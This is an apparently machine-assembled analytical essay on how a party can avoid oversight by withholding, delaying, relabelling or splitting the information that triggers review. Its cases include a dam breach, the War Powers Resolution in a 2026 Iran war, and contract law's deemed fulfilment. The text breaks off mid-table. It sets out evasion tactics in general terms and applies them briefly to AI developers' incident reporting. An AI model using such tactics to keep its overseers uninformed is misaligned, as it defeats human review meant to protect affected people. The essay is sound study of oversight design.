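# Can one party avoid oversight by withholding the information that triggers it?

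## What an oversight trigger is and how withholding could defeat it

Oversight means that one party reviews the conduct of another and has some power to correct it, as when regulators inspect power stations or legislative committees question intelligence agencies. Few reviewers can watch everything all the time, so laws, licences and contracts often tie the start of a review to an event, such as a bank's losses passing a limit or a drug maker learning of a patient's death. In many cases, the party that would be reviewed is also the one that knows whether the event has happened. Lawyers, political scientists and economists have each faced the question, in their own field, of whether that party can avoid review by keeping quiet. Recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) raise it again, because the companies that build AI systems usually hold the data on how those systems behave.

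An *oversight trigger* is a rule that starts a review, a deadline or a duty when a stated condition holds. The *input* is the fact, document, measurement or judgement that shows whether that condition holds. The *gatekeeper* is the party whose report, measurement or judgement decides whether the trigger fires, and the *reviewer* is the court, regulator, auditor, legislature or board that acts once it fires. *Withholding* means having an input, or being required to obtain it, and not passing it to the reviewer.

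A dam's operator might have to notify a public inspectorate when the water passes 40 metres, with only that notice starting an inspection. The water level is the input, the operator is the gatekeeper and the inspectorate is the reviewer. If the water reaches 41 metres and the operator sends nothing, no inspector comes, and the inspectorate's file looks the same as it would if the water had stayed at 35 metres.

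Something close to this happened at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric project in Missouri, which operates under a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). On 14 December 2005, the wall of the project's upper reservoir failed. According to FERC's *Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Project (P-2277) Dam Breach Incident*, the reservoir emptied in about half an hour, and the flood destroyed a house and injured the five people living in it. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006) describes the weeks before the breach. Water spilled over the top of the reservoir on 25 September. Two days later the operator, AmerenUE, discovered that its instruments were misreading the water level, and on 4 October it found that the sensors themselves were not working properly. The company adjusted the readings and moved the probes meant to shut off the pumps. It did not tell FERC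 about any of this until after the breach.

FERC's enforcement staff alleged that a timely report might have prevented the disaster. AmerenUE agreed to pay $15 million and neither admitted nor denied the violations. The staff alleged late notification and imprudent engineering, but did not allege a plan to escape inspection. The case is therefore good evidence of how much can depend on one party giving notice, though it provides no evidence about motive.

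### Notice, measurement and judgement

A trigger can depend on one party in three ways, and the dam is easiest to follow if we vary it a little.

In the version above, only the operator can give *notice*. A farmer in the valley might see that the water has passed the 40-metre mark and telephone the inspectorate, but under the rule her call does not trigger oversight. This dependence on the operator is purely legal, since other people have the information too.

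Suppose anyone may report, but the only gauge is on the operator's site. Then only the operator can *measure*, and the farmer can report only an impression. FERC's licence for Taum Sauk tried to limit this kind of dependence by requiring AmerenUE to install the gauges FERC thought necessary and to get FERC's approval before altering them. The enforcement staff alleged that, without approval, the company raised the shutoff probes, delayed their response by a minute and reprogrammed them to work in series instead of in parallel. Relying on a single sensor is also risky without any concealment, because even an honest operator will send no notice if that sensor has come loose and reads low.

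In a final version of the example, the gauge is on a public website and the rule requires the operator to notify when the water is "dangerously high". Everyone can see the water level, but notification still depends on the operator judging that the threshold has been crossed. Congress has had this problem with the US executive's duty to keep it informed of intelligence activities. At a US House hearing in the 111th Congress (2009–2010), one member described disputes over what "significant" means in that duty. The member also reported an argument that the executive need not notify Congress of an activity unless it is "operational", a word that does not appear in the statute.

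In practice, gatekeepers often hold more than one of these positions. Under the European Union's incident-reporting rules, AI developers can see the safety problems and also decide whether to escalate them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) repeats the label "detection asymmetry" for this position. It matters which kind of dependence is present, because a remedy for one can leave the others in place. For example, a hotline for farmers is of little use if nobody outside the fence can read the gauge.

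### The argument for circumvention

The case for thinking that withholding works has four premises.

1. Review starts only when the input arrives.
2. Only one party can supply it.
3. Its absence tells the reviewer nothing.
4. Keeping it back costs that party less than the review would.

If all four hold, the party can avoid review and has reason to.

Premises 1 and 2 give the operator the ability to withhold, because the inspectorate cannot act without a notice and only the operator can send one. These premises alone do not imply that anyone will withhold, since many reporting systems satisfy both and seem to run on the honesty of the people who fill in the forms. Premises 3 and 4 supply the incentive. If silence counted against the operator, and the consequences of silence or of later discovery were worse for it than an inspection, a calculating operator would send the notice.

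Premise 3, if anything, understates the reviewer's difficulty. Suppose the water passes 40 metres in one year out of ten and operators report half of those crossings. Over a hundred years of dam operation, there would be ten crossings and five notices, leaving ninety-five silent years, five of which had an unreported crossing. An inspectorate that hears nothing in a given year should therefore lower its estimate of the chance of a crossing from 10 per cent to about 5. An operator who withholds a notice benefits from the other operators' honesty, since their notices make a silent year look safe.

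Premise 4 is the one most likely to vary from case to case. It compares the operator's losses from sending the notice (the inspection itself, the electricity it cannot sell while the reservoir is low, and any repairs the inspectors order) with the risks of withholding it, which are the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss, plus the harm that an inspection might have prevented. An operator who fears a collapse as much as the inspectorate does may call the inspectors in unprompted. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, the political scientist Mathew McCubbins lists three conditions under which someone who delegates a task loses by it: the agent may act without prior consent, the two parties' interests conflict, and the one who delegated has no effective check afterwards. Premise 4 is such a conflict of interest, limited to the decision whether to send the notice. Premises 1 and 2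 describe one way of lacking a check.

I think the argument is uncontroversially valid, so resisting its conclusion for a particular trigger requires finding a false premise or making one false.

Institutions have found ways to counter each of these premises. They counter premise 1 by treating a blocked condition as met or by starting reviews without a report. They counter premise 2 by getting the same information from a second source, premise 3 by drawing conclusions from silence, and premise 4 by requiring parties to report and penalizing silence.

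Oversight can also fail when nobody has withheld anything. If the dam is already unsafe at 38 metres but the rule sets the trigger level higher, no inspection will follow even if the operator is candid. If the inspectorate receives the notice and does not act on it, the trigger has worked but the reviewer has failed. Sometimes no single party has the information the trigger depends on. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI incidents through a set of escalation criteria and found that gaps in data and definitions produced blind spots later in the process. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but be unable to see the harm that follows outside its own systems. A rule that requires confirmed harm then misses the event, however honest the developer is.

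### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists' standard terms for how reviewers learn of trouble come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which discusses how the US Congress supervises executive agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do "at its own initiative", both to find violations and to discourage them (quoted in Johnson, 2003, *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress then responds to the complaints.

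McCubbins and Schwartz used the distinction to answer critics who took the scarcity of patrols as a sign that Congress had given up control. They found alarms to be the more prominent method. But Johnson reports later data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach in which patrols had overtaken alarms, at least in the domestic policy areas Aberbach studied.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on the person who raises the alarm, whom Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call the sentinel. They describe several ways a sentinel's interests distort the signal. An agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one by mistake, much as students protest only low grades. A judge who dissents too readily, hoping that a higher court will step in, may find that the higher court stops paying attention. Bawn, in *Comment on Lupia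 and McCubbins*, makes the general point that the agency's decisions affect the people who raise alarms, so their reports are not necessarily credible.

In all these cases, though, someone other than the party under review sounds the alarm. The dam operator is under review and also holds the alarm, which makes this a special case, and a worse one than the label "alarm" suggests. An aggrieved client tends to sound the alarm too often, whereas an operator who dislikes inspections will sound it too seldom. The alarm also deters less. Cameron and Gordon note that an agency may behave because it expects someone to sound the alarm, but an operator has no such reason if only it can do so. A distinction from economics may be more accurate here than the alarm metaphor. In *Auditing Disclosure*, Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff distinguish disclosure, whose content the informed party chooses, from auditing,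 in which the uninformed party tries to verify the facts itself. A trigger that only the operator's notice can set off is disclosure, even where the law requires that notice.

McCubbins argues that bureaucrats in most of government rarely monopolise information, because legislators can also draw on their own staff, interest groups and private citizens. The harder task for legislators is to judge whether what they hear is accurate. Intelligence agencies come much closer to such a monopoly. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, argue that fire alarms work badly there because secrecy leaves few outsiders able to pull them. They quote former senator Mike DeWine describing officials who answer questions only if the questioner already knows the right ones to ask.

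In the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s, withholding survived direct questions from Congress but eventually failed. Johnson recounts that staff of the National Security Council ran privately financed covert operations in Nicaragua outside the intelligence agencies. The leaders of the congressional intelligence committees had suspicions and asked the staff about the operations face to face, but the staff denied them. A newspaper in the Middle East brought the operation to light in 1986, which showed that Premise 2 was false, though the people relying on it had believed it.

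Ordinary patrols can fill the same gap. After the Taum Sauk plant was rebuilt following the 2005 breach, a fire there caused $10 million in damage, and the utility did not report it promptly. Staff of the state's Public Service Commission learned of the fire eight days later, when they saw the damage on a trip, as the Associated Press reported in *More trouble for Ameren's Taum Sauk plant* (2011).

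### Why reviewers rely on the gatekeeper at all

The most obvious reason to write a trigger that depends on the party under review, despite this risk, is cost. A dam's operator reads the gauge anyway and can pass on the number in a minute, while posting an inspector at every dam means paying salaries. McCubbins similarly explains that politicians prefer alarms to patrols because patrolling takes time and may turn up trouble that no constituent cares about.

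Gatekeepers also tend to know more than reviewers. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) observes that people often delegate because of differences in expertise or in the cost of gathering information, so a reviewer who could do without the gatekeeper's knowledge might not have delegated at all. AI policy follows the same reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that regulations and standards typically give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems, which work from the operational data they can access. It adds that effective monitoring also needs users, outside auditors and researchers.

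A gatekeeper can also spare the reviewer needless work. An operator who knows that wind on the water caused last night's reading of 40.2 metres can say so before anyone drives out. Without such a filter, reviewers get more cases than they can handle. Gomez and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a harm is continuous and spread across the world, so the conditions for escalating it are always met. A trigger that is always active doesn't help the reviewer decide where to look.

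The remaining reason to listen to the gatekeeper is confidentiality. Unlike cost, expertise and filtering, which leave a reviewer free to listen to other people as well, it is a reason to keep those people out. Grossman and Simon describe how secrecy limits intelligence oversight. Public hearings are rare, and committee members may not discuss even unclassified material in public without the committee's approval. When the National Security Agency monitored international calls and emails without warrants, Congress could not use its ordinary tools to rouse public concern. The programme came under wide scrutiny only after the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

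## Withholding compared with delaying, relabelling, splitting and not looking

A dam operator who must give notice when the water passes 40 metres has other ways to keep inspectors away besides staying silent. Most of them are also evasions, but one, keeping the water low, is what the inspectorate wanted. The table shows how each would work.

| Conduct | What the operator does | Usual legal position |
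|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Reads 41 metres and sends nothing | Unlawful where a rule requires the notice, otherwise generally lawful |
| Falsifying | Reads 41 metres and reports 39 | Unlawful almost everywhere |
| Delaying | Reads 41 metres in March and gives notice in June | Unlawful if the rule sets a deadline |
| Relabelling | Reports 41 metres as "routine maintenance", a category that brings no inspector | Depends on whether the label is defensible |
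| Splitting | Where any release above 1,000 cubic metres needs a notice, releases 600 twice | Lawful unless the rule bans splitting or adds related events together |
| Not looking | Removes the gauge before the flood season | Unlawful where a rule requires measurement, otherwise depends on what the operator already believed |
| Preventing the event | Opens the gates and holds the water at 39 metres | Compliance |

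Not looking and delaying can both overlap with withholding. An operator who has a duty to measure and removes the gauge is withholding, because the duty covers obtaining the reading as well as reporting it. Delay is temporary withholding, but the information can still arrive too late to matter. AmerenUE told FERC about its faulty sensors only after the reservoir had emptied. A gatekeeper can also exploit somebody else's deadline. Mendelson and Wiener note in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* that a US agency could send a draft regulation to the White House for review just before a court-ordered date for issuing it, leaving reviewers almost no time.

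Falsifying information is riskier than staying silent because it leaves evidence, such as a signed report of 39 metres that an investigator can compare with a photograph of the waterline. Falsifying is also unlawful in more situations. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even if no rule required the statement, whereas silence is usually an offence only if a rule required disclosure.

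Relabelling can prevent a review even when the reviewer has every fact, because the dispute is over which category the facts belong in. More information won't settle that, so someone needs the authority to decide the category.

Splitting and prevention can look alike because both keep a number under a threshold, but prevention reduces the danger, while splitting only changes the count. Keeping the water at 39 metres is prevention because it puts less pressure on the wall, whereas splitting a release of 1,200 cubic metres into two of 600 still puts the same amount of water into the valley.

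The US rules on cash deposits make the same distinction. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $19,000 can avoid the report, without lying to anyone, by depositing $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Wednesday. In 1986, Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to split deposits for the purpose of evading the report. The law applies even if the customer earned the money honestly, but a shop that deposits $9,500 a week because that is what it takes in commits no offence. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

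A ban that depends on purpose is hard to apply from the records alone, since a shop that routinely deposits small amounts of cash can have the same bank statements as someone who splits deposits to avoid a bank report. The Internal Revenue Service seized money for suspected splitting from small businesses whose earnings were lawful. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was split up to hide another crime.

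### The sixty-day clock of the War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a US president may use force without Congress's approval, specifically addresses withholding. Congress passed it over Richard Nixon's veto in November 1973, after a war in Vietnam that had included the secret bombing of Cambodia.

Section 4(a) of the War Powers Resolution requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of certain deployments made without a declaration of war. Section 4(a)(1) covers sending forces into hostilities, or into situations where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. Other parts of section 4(a) cover sending combat-equipped troops into foreign territory and greatly reinforcing those already there, but these deployments do not start the 60-day clock.

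Section 5(b) sets that clock. The President must end the use of force within 60 days unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation, extended the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The President can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title starts the 60 days when a report "is submitted or is required to be submitted", whichever is earlier. If a war begins on 28 February, the report is due on 2 March, and the deadline for ending the war is 1 May whether or not the President sends the report. This makes premise 1 of the argument for circumvention false, because withholding the report does not delay the deadline. The clause resembles deemed fulfilment, the rule that treats a condition as met when the party it would burden wrongfully prevented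 it from being met.

Presidents have mostly sent reports, but without citing section 4(a)(1), the provision that would start the clock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, presidents submitted 168 reports from 1975 to March 2017, and only one cited that section. It was Gerald Ford's 1975 report on the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and US forces had already disengaged when he sent it. Presidents usually say they are reporting "consistent with" the Resolution, which leaves open which part of section 4(a) applies.

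Bridgeman's later count in *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (2020) covers only the 48-hour reports, so its total is smaller, at 105 through the end of 2019. It also found only one that named section 4(a)(1). But researchers who compared the reports with the executive branch's own interpretations of "hostilities" concluded that 38 fell under that section. In 17 of those cases the action ended within two days, so the 60-day deadline never mattered. In 19 of the other 21, the President estimated only that the action would last as long as the mission took. The next report is not due for six months, about four months after the 60 days end. Congress therefore often could not tell from the reports whether the clock had started or was still running.

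Presidents have also split operations. During the "Tanker War" of 1987–88, Ronald Reagan's administration sent six reports on clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf. In the last three, it wrote that it regarded the incident as closed, or used similar words, so that any further clash would start a new 60-day period. Barack Obama's administration relabelled its Libya operation in 2011. It reported the bombing at the start, but at the deadline it argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities because the mission, the risk to US forces, the chance of escalation and the means used were all limited. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, as Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) recounts.

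Congress once supplied the missing label itself. After hostile fire killed US Marines in Lebanon in August 1983, it passed a law declaring that section 4(a)(1) had applied since 29 August. In return, it authorised the mission for another 18 months.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March. His report used the "consistent with" formula and did not name section 4(a)(1) (Anderson, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, 2026). A ceasefire began on 7 April. On 30 April, the day before the 60-day deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire" (quoted in Reason, *Trump Had 60 Days to End the Iran War*, 2026).

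In his letter to Congress on 1 May, Trump wrote that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities that began on 28 February "have terminated". He thereby conceded that hostilities had begun, which earlier presidents had usually avoided saying, so the dispute was now about whether they had ended.

The fighting resumed on 7 July. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*. NDTV's *Trump Sends Congress Formal Notice That Iran Conflict Has Resumed* reports that the administration regarded this as opening a new 60-day window. The letter seems to have come about a day after the 48-hour deadline, but under section 5(b) a late report gives no extra time.

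The deadline depends heavily on whether a ceasefire pauses the 60-day clock or ends the hostilities. On 7 April, 36 of the 60 days had passed. If the clock paused then and restarted on 7 July, the remaining 24 days ran out at the end of July. If the hostilities had ended, a new period ran until about 7 September. If the ceasefire did neither, the time expired on 1 May. On 24 September, an Iranian-American advocacy group sued over what it described as continuing airstrikes and a naval blockade. By then, all three dates had passed, unless another break had restarted the count.

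The executive branch's position is partly reasonable. A president who really stops fighting has done what section 5(b) requires, much as an operator who lowers the water has complied. The Resolution does not define "hostilities", and in 1975 the State Department told Congress that it took the word to mean that US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". Administrations of both parties have relied on similar readings. *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, published in Executive Functions, rejects the May letter's conclusion but accepts that a peace agreement followed by military drawdowns would have stopped the clock under almost any definition.

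Trump and senior officials have also argued publicly that the Constitution does not allow Congress to limit the Commander in Chief in this way, although the May letter did not make that argument. The executive branch has not consistently supported it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress may, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit, and in 1993 it considered the limit constitutional in most circumstances. No court has ruled on the question.

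The May letter is weak on the facts. The United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. On 19 April a US destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then seized. On 5 May the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Section 4(a)(1) also covers imminent hostilities, which the State Department defined in its 1975 letter as a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. Section 5(b) requires the President to end the *use of armed forces* that the report concerned, which is broader than ending exchanges of fire. Previous administrations that treated clashes as separate incidents at least filed a report on each. Anderson, writing on 8 May, found no public sign that this administration had done so for the blockade or the seizure.

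On balance, the critics' reading is better. A ceasefire can satisfy the Resolution, but during this one US forces blockaded the other side's ports and exchanged fire with it.

### Why a clause against silence did not bind

Under the clause in section 5(b), Congress no longer needs the President's report to start the clock. It still depends on the President's judgement, because a report is "required" only if forces are in hostilities or about to be, and the President decides that first. This is like the dam with a public gauge whose operator must give notice when the water is "dangerously high". By May 2026 the main facts, including the blockade, were public, so a further report would have added little.

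Courts have been unwilling to settle disputes like this one. Anderson explains that judges have dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the President broke the law. Some treated the dispute as a political question for the elected branches. Individual members of Congress generally lack standing because they cannot show the kind of personal injury that would let them sue. Anderson thinks a ruling has become more likely since *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should decide whether a president's actions violate a statute, even in foreign affairs. He also considers service members and perhaps states plausible plaintiffs. The group that sued in September relies instead on injuries to its members' relatives in Iran, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without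 Congressional approval*. Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional* reports that eight Iranian civilians who lost family members later joined the suit, and that the plaintiffs asked for an expedited ruling.

Congress lost much of its power to settle the question in 1983. The Resolution originally let a simple majority of both chambers order troops home without the President's signature. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in immigration law, and most lawyers now think this one is unconstitutional too. Congress can still pass a withdrawal order in the ordinary way, but the President can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Resolution was designed so that a president needed a majority to continue a war past the deadline, but in practice opponents now need two-thirds to stop one. Both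 chambers passed a resolution in June 2026 directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran, and the strikes resumed the following month.

In 2023 Congress added a duty to report within 48 hours of any incident in which US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, including defensive ones, if no other report covers it. These reports give Congress better information but do not trigger a deadline, and Congress's main difficulty over Iran was enforcement.

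The Resolution does seem to have some influence. Senator Susan Collins switched her vote in April and said she did so because the operation was passing the 60-day limit. Anderson argues more broadly that administrations adjust the pace and scope of their operations so they can claim to comply, partly because they will need money from Congress later. Anderson's claim is harder to check, since an administration may have military or diplomatic reasons for the same adjustments.

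### Relabelling and splitting when the reviewer controls the threshold

Similar tactics appear to work less well against the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews draft regulations for the White House. A rule with an expected annual effect of $100 million or more counts as "economically significant", and the agency proposing it must prepare a detailed analysis of costs and benefits. To avoid this, an agency could understate the effect, split the rule into several smaller ones, or issue its policy as a "guidance document", which is not legally binding but often changes what companies do.

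Mendelson and Wiener doubt that these tactics succeed often. OIRA makes the final decision on whether a rule is significant, and it reviews most rules for reasons other than their cost, so keeping a rule under $100 million may not avoid review. Companies that object to a divided rule can tell OIRA. Splitting also makes more work for the agency, which has to prepare several proposals. Above all, the agency will submit other rules later, and OIRA can then demand more information or take longer. For a time, the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to send OIRA its rules with an impact of more than $25 million, partly to deter splitting.

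The available data fit this account but do not prove it. Mendelson and Wiener cite a study by Alex Acs and Charles Cameron of 25 agencies from 1995 to 2010, which found no clear evidence of splitting. That could mean that OIRA deters the tactic, that agencies seldom want to use it, or that successful cases are hard to see. The known examples are only the cases that somebody caught. In 1993, for example, the *Washington Post* reported on new labelling requirements for meat and poultry that the responsible agency had not sent to OIRA. OIRA's head telephoned the agency, which then submitted the rule.

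Relabelling can still avoid part of a review. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services used a guidance document to define the "essential health benefits" that certain insurance plans must cover. OIRA saw and cleared the document, but critics objected that calling it guidance had let the department skip a cost-benefit analysis. Mendelson and Wiener suspect that agencies can avoid oversight more easily by making policy through enforcement cases and legal settlements, which OIRA does not review and has more trouble detecting.

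OIRA has an advantage over Congress because it decides what counts as significant and deals repeatedly with the same agencies. Congress also deals repeatedly with the President, through the annual budget, but it cannot enforce its own reading of "hostilities" by a simple vote.

### Removing the gauge

In all the tactics so far, the gatekeeper knows what happened. An operator might prefer not to know, especially if the duty to report applies only to what it knows. US law limits this strategy through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it.

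The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any US patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. He found no infringement, but SEB had a patent. SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe it, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement.

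The Court held that wilful blindness could stand in for that knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and deliberately acted to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. The Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of such a risk but did not. It rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", as too weak.

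Suppose a dam operator sees water near the top of the wall after a week of rain and sends the only gauge away for calibration. The operator believes the level has probably passed 40 metres and has acted to avoid confirming it, so both conditions for wilful blindness hold. If instead the gauge broke last year and the operator never thought about the level, neither condition holds, and the operator may be negligent but is not wilfully blind.

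An operator who suspects trouble but never installed a gauge is harder to classify. The operator has the belief, but it is less clear that failing to install a gauge is a "deliberate action". A close parallel in patent law is a company that tells its engineers not to read other people's patents. In *Motiva Patents v. Sony* (2019), a federal judge in Texas allowed a claim against the phone maker HTC to proceed on the theory that such a policy could amount to wilful blindness, but other courts have been less receptive to that theory. An AI developer that chooses not to test for a dangerous capability would raise the same question.

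Even a clear case of wilful blindness establishes only the operator's knowledge. The inspectorate must still prove that the water passed 40 metres, and the missing gauge would have been the best evidence of that. A rule requiring a working gauge avoids this problem, because the inspectorate then needs to prove only that the gauge was gone.

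## Treating a blocked condition as met

Deemed fulfilment is a rule from contract law that resembles the War Powers Resolution's clause against silence. Many contracts oblige one party to pay only once a condition is met, and sometimes that party can stop the condition from being met. If it does, a court that applies the rule makes it pay anyway, which defeats premise 1 of the argument for circumvention.

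The leading case is *Mackay v Dick* (1881), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords about a steam-powered digging machine. A railway builder agreed to pay for the machine if it could dig 350 cubic yards of clay in a day, in a trial at the buyer's own cutting. The seller delivered the machine, but the buyer never prepared a proper face of clay for it to dig, so the trial could not go ahead and nobody learned whether the machine would have passed.

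The House of Lords made the buyer pay, but its judges gave different reasons. The extracts from a later judgment in Hearsay (2025), an Australian legal journal, set out both lines of reasoning. Lord Watson held that the sellers "must be taken to have fulfilled the condition", because the buyer's fault had prevented them from fulfilling it. He took this rule from Scots law, which had borrowed it from the civil law, the tradition that descends from Roman law. Lord Blackburn thought the contract already obliged the buyer to keep and pay for the machine unless it failed a fair trial. Without a trial it could not fail, so the buyer owed the price and the court did not need to treat the condition as fulfilled. He also read into the contract a duty on each side to do its part in carrying out the bargain, which lawyers now call the duty of cooperation.

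Lord Selborne, the remaining judge, agreed with both speeches. For more than a century afterwards, lawyers disagreed about whether Lord Watson's rule was part of English law.

### The unopened deposit accounts in King Crude

The UK Supreme Court settled the question in a dispute over three second-hand oil tankers. In late April 2020, three companies agreed to buy them on a standard shipping form. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *King Crude Carriers SA and Others v Ridgebury November LLC and Others* (2025) gives the prices as $17.4 million, $19.4 million and $12.6 million. Each buyer owed a 10 per cent deposit, for a total of $4.94 million.

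The buyers had to pay the deposits to a third party, the deposit holder, within three banking days after it confirmed in writing that the accounts were open. To open them, the deposit holder needed identity documents from both sides, which both had promised to send without delay. The buyers sent none, so the deposit holder never opened the accounts or sent its confirmation, and the three days never began. In late May and early June the sellers cancelled the contracts and claimed the deposits.

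The buyers admitted that they had broken the contracts, so the dispute was about the remedy. Slaughter and May's *The Contract Prevails* (2025) explains that someone who claims a debt recovers a fixed sum that has fallen due, without having to prove any loss. Someone who claims damages recovers only the loss they can prove. The courts assumed that the tankers were worth more than the agreed price when the sellers cancelled. On that assumption, the sellers could resell at a profit, so the buyers said they owed no more than a token sum.

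Before the case reached the Supreme Court, a majority of the arbitrators ordered the buyers to pay the deposits. In 2023 a High Court judge, Mrs Justice Dias, reversed that decision, holding that English law had no rule of deemed fulfilment. In 2024 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed hers. According to 7KBW's *King Crude SA v Ridgebury November LLC [2025] UKSC 39* (2025), written by the chambers of one of the buyers' barristers, the Court of Appeal held that a party who owes money cannot rely on the failure of a condition if it caused that failure, unless the contract indicates otherwise. The court made exceptions for conditions that consist of the other side's main performance, or that the other side must prove as part of its claim.

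In November 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found for the buyers. The official summary, the UK Supreme Court's *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025), lists six reasons:

1. Lord Watson had cited no English authority.
2. Later English cases conflicted, and those that supported him might have reached the same result through damages.
3. The rule would upset settled law on sales of goods and land, and the Court of Appeal's exceptions were too uncertain to prevent this. A buyer who wrongly stopped ownership from passing, for example, might owe the full price of goods that the seller still owned.
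4. The rule was a fiction, since nobody had in fact met the condition, and fictions obscure a court's reasoning.
5. Enforcing the terms that the parties agreed makes outcomes more predictable.
6. Rejecting the rule causes no injustice, because damages adequately compensate for the breach.

The sellers also argued that the contracts, properly read, required payment. Otherwise, their barrister said, the buyers could escape a promise to pay by the "cunning plan" of breaking a promise to send some forms. The Court replied that the parties would not have made the deposit conditional if they had wanted it paid regardless. It accepted that courts often stop a party from using its own breach to end a contract or to claim a benefit under one. These buyers were doing neither, because they relied on the failed condition only as a defence. The Court added that English contract law "permits efficient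 breach", meaning that a party may break a contract, pay compensation and keep any gain.

### Whether damages are enough

The Court's sixth reason is the most doubtful. Under the contracts, if a buyer lodged the deposit and then failed to pay for the ship, the sellers could cancel, keep the deposit, and claim any loss beyond it. That buyer pays the deposit or the loss, whichever is larger, while a buyer who never sends the forms pays only the loss.

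The deposit on the $17.4 million tanker is $1.74 million. Leaving expenses aside, if the ship's market value falls to $15 million, the seller loses $2.4 million, and the buyer pays that amount whether or not he lodged the deposit. If the value falls only to $17 million, a buyer who lodged the deposit pays $1.74 million, while one who withheld the forms pays $400,000. At $18 million, the buyer who withheld the forms pays almost nothing. Withholding them saves money whenever the ship is worth more than $15.66 million, which is 90 per cent of the price. A buyer can therefore avoid the deposit, which was meant as security against default, by defaulting early enough.

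A good reply to this is that the sellers still owned ships that had risen in value, and the Court pointed out that a debt claim may give a claimant more than its net loss. The sellers had also agreed to wait for their security when they could have insisted on a deposit at signing. Kennedy and Morton agreed with the Court of Appeal's decision, but in *The Death of Deemed Fulfilment* they still consider the certainty of the new ruling beneficial.

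The sellers may also be able to recover the money as damages. Had the buyers sent the forms, the deposits would presumably have fallen due, so the sellers could argue that they lost the deposits. In *The Blankenstein* (1985), a majority of the Court of Appeal awarded damages on that reasoning against a buyer who had refused to sign the sale document. The Supreme Court was answering preliminary questions and did not decide whether the King Crude sellers could recover damages on the same basis. If they can, its sixth reason is sound. Otherwise, the buyers avoided nearly $5 million in deposits by not returning the forms, and it is hard to see why the sellers should regard a token payment as adequate.

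The sixth reason is weaker still for oversight. Unlike the seller of a ship, an inspectorate that hears nothing from a dam operator has nothing to resell and usually cannot claim damages. The people who live in the valley bear the harm, and paying compensation after a flood is no substitute for inspecting the dam beforehand. A regulator in England needs a written rule if it wants a blocked condition to be treated as met.

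### Breach, bad faith and causation

Other legal systems kept deemed fulfilment or something close to it. Section 162 of the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* treats a condition as met if the party it would disadvantage prevented it in bad faith. It also treats a condition as unmet if the party it would benefit brought it about in bad faith. Article 156 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, reproduced in Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, also requires bad faith. The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules that parties to international commercial contracts can choose to adopt. Article 5.3.3, as given in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, stops a party from relying on the failure of a condition if it prevented the condition in breach of its duty of good faith or cooperation.

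US courts call their version the prevention doctrine. Its usual statement is section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential but non-binding summary of US contract law. Under section 245, a court excuses a condition on a party's duty if that party's own breach "contributes materially" to the condition's failure.

| Rule | What the obstructing party must have done | Link to the failed condition | Result |
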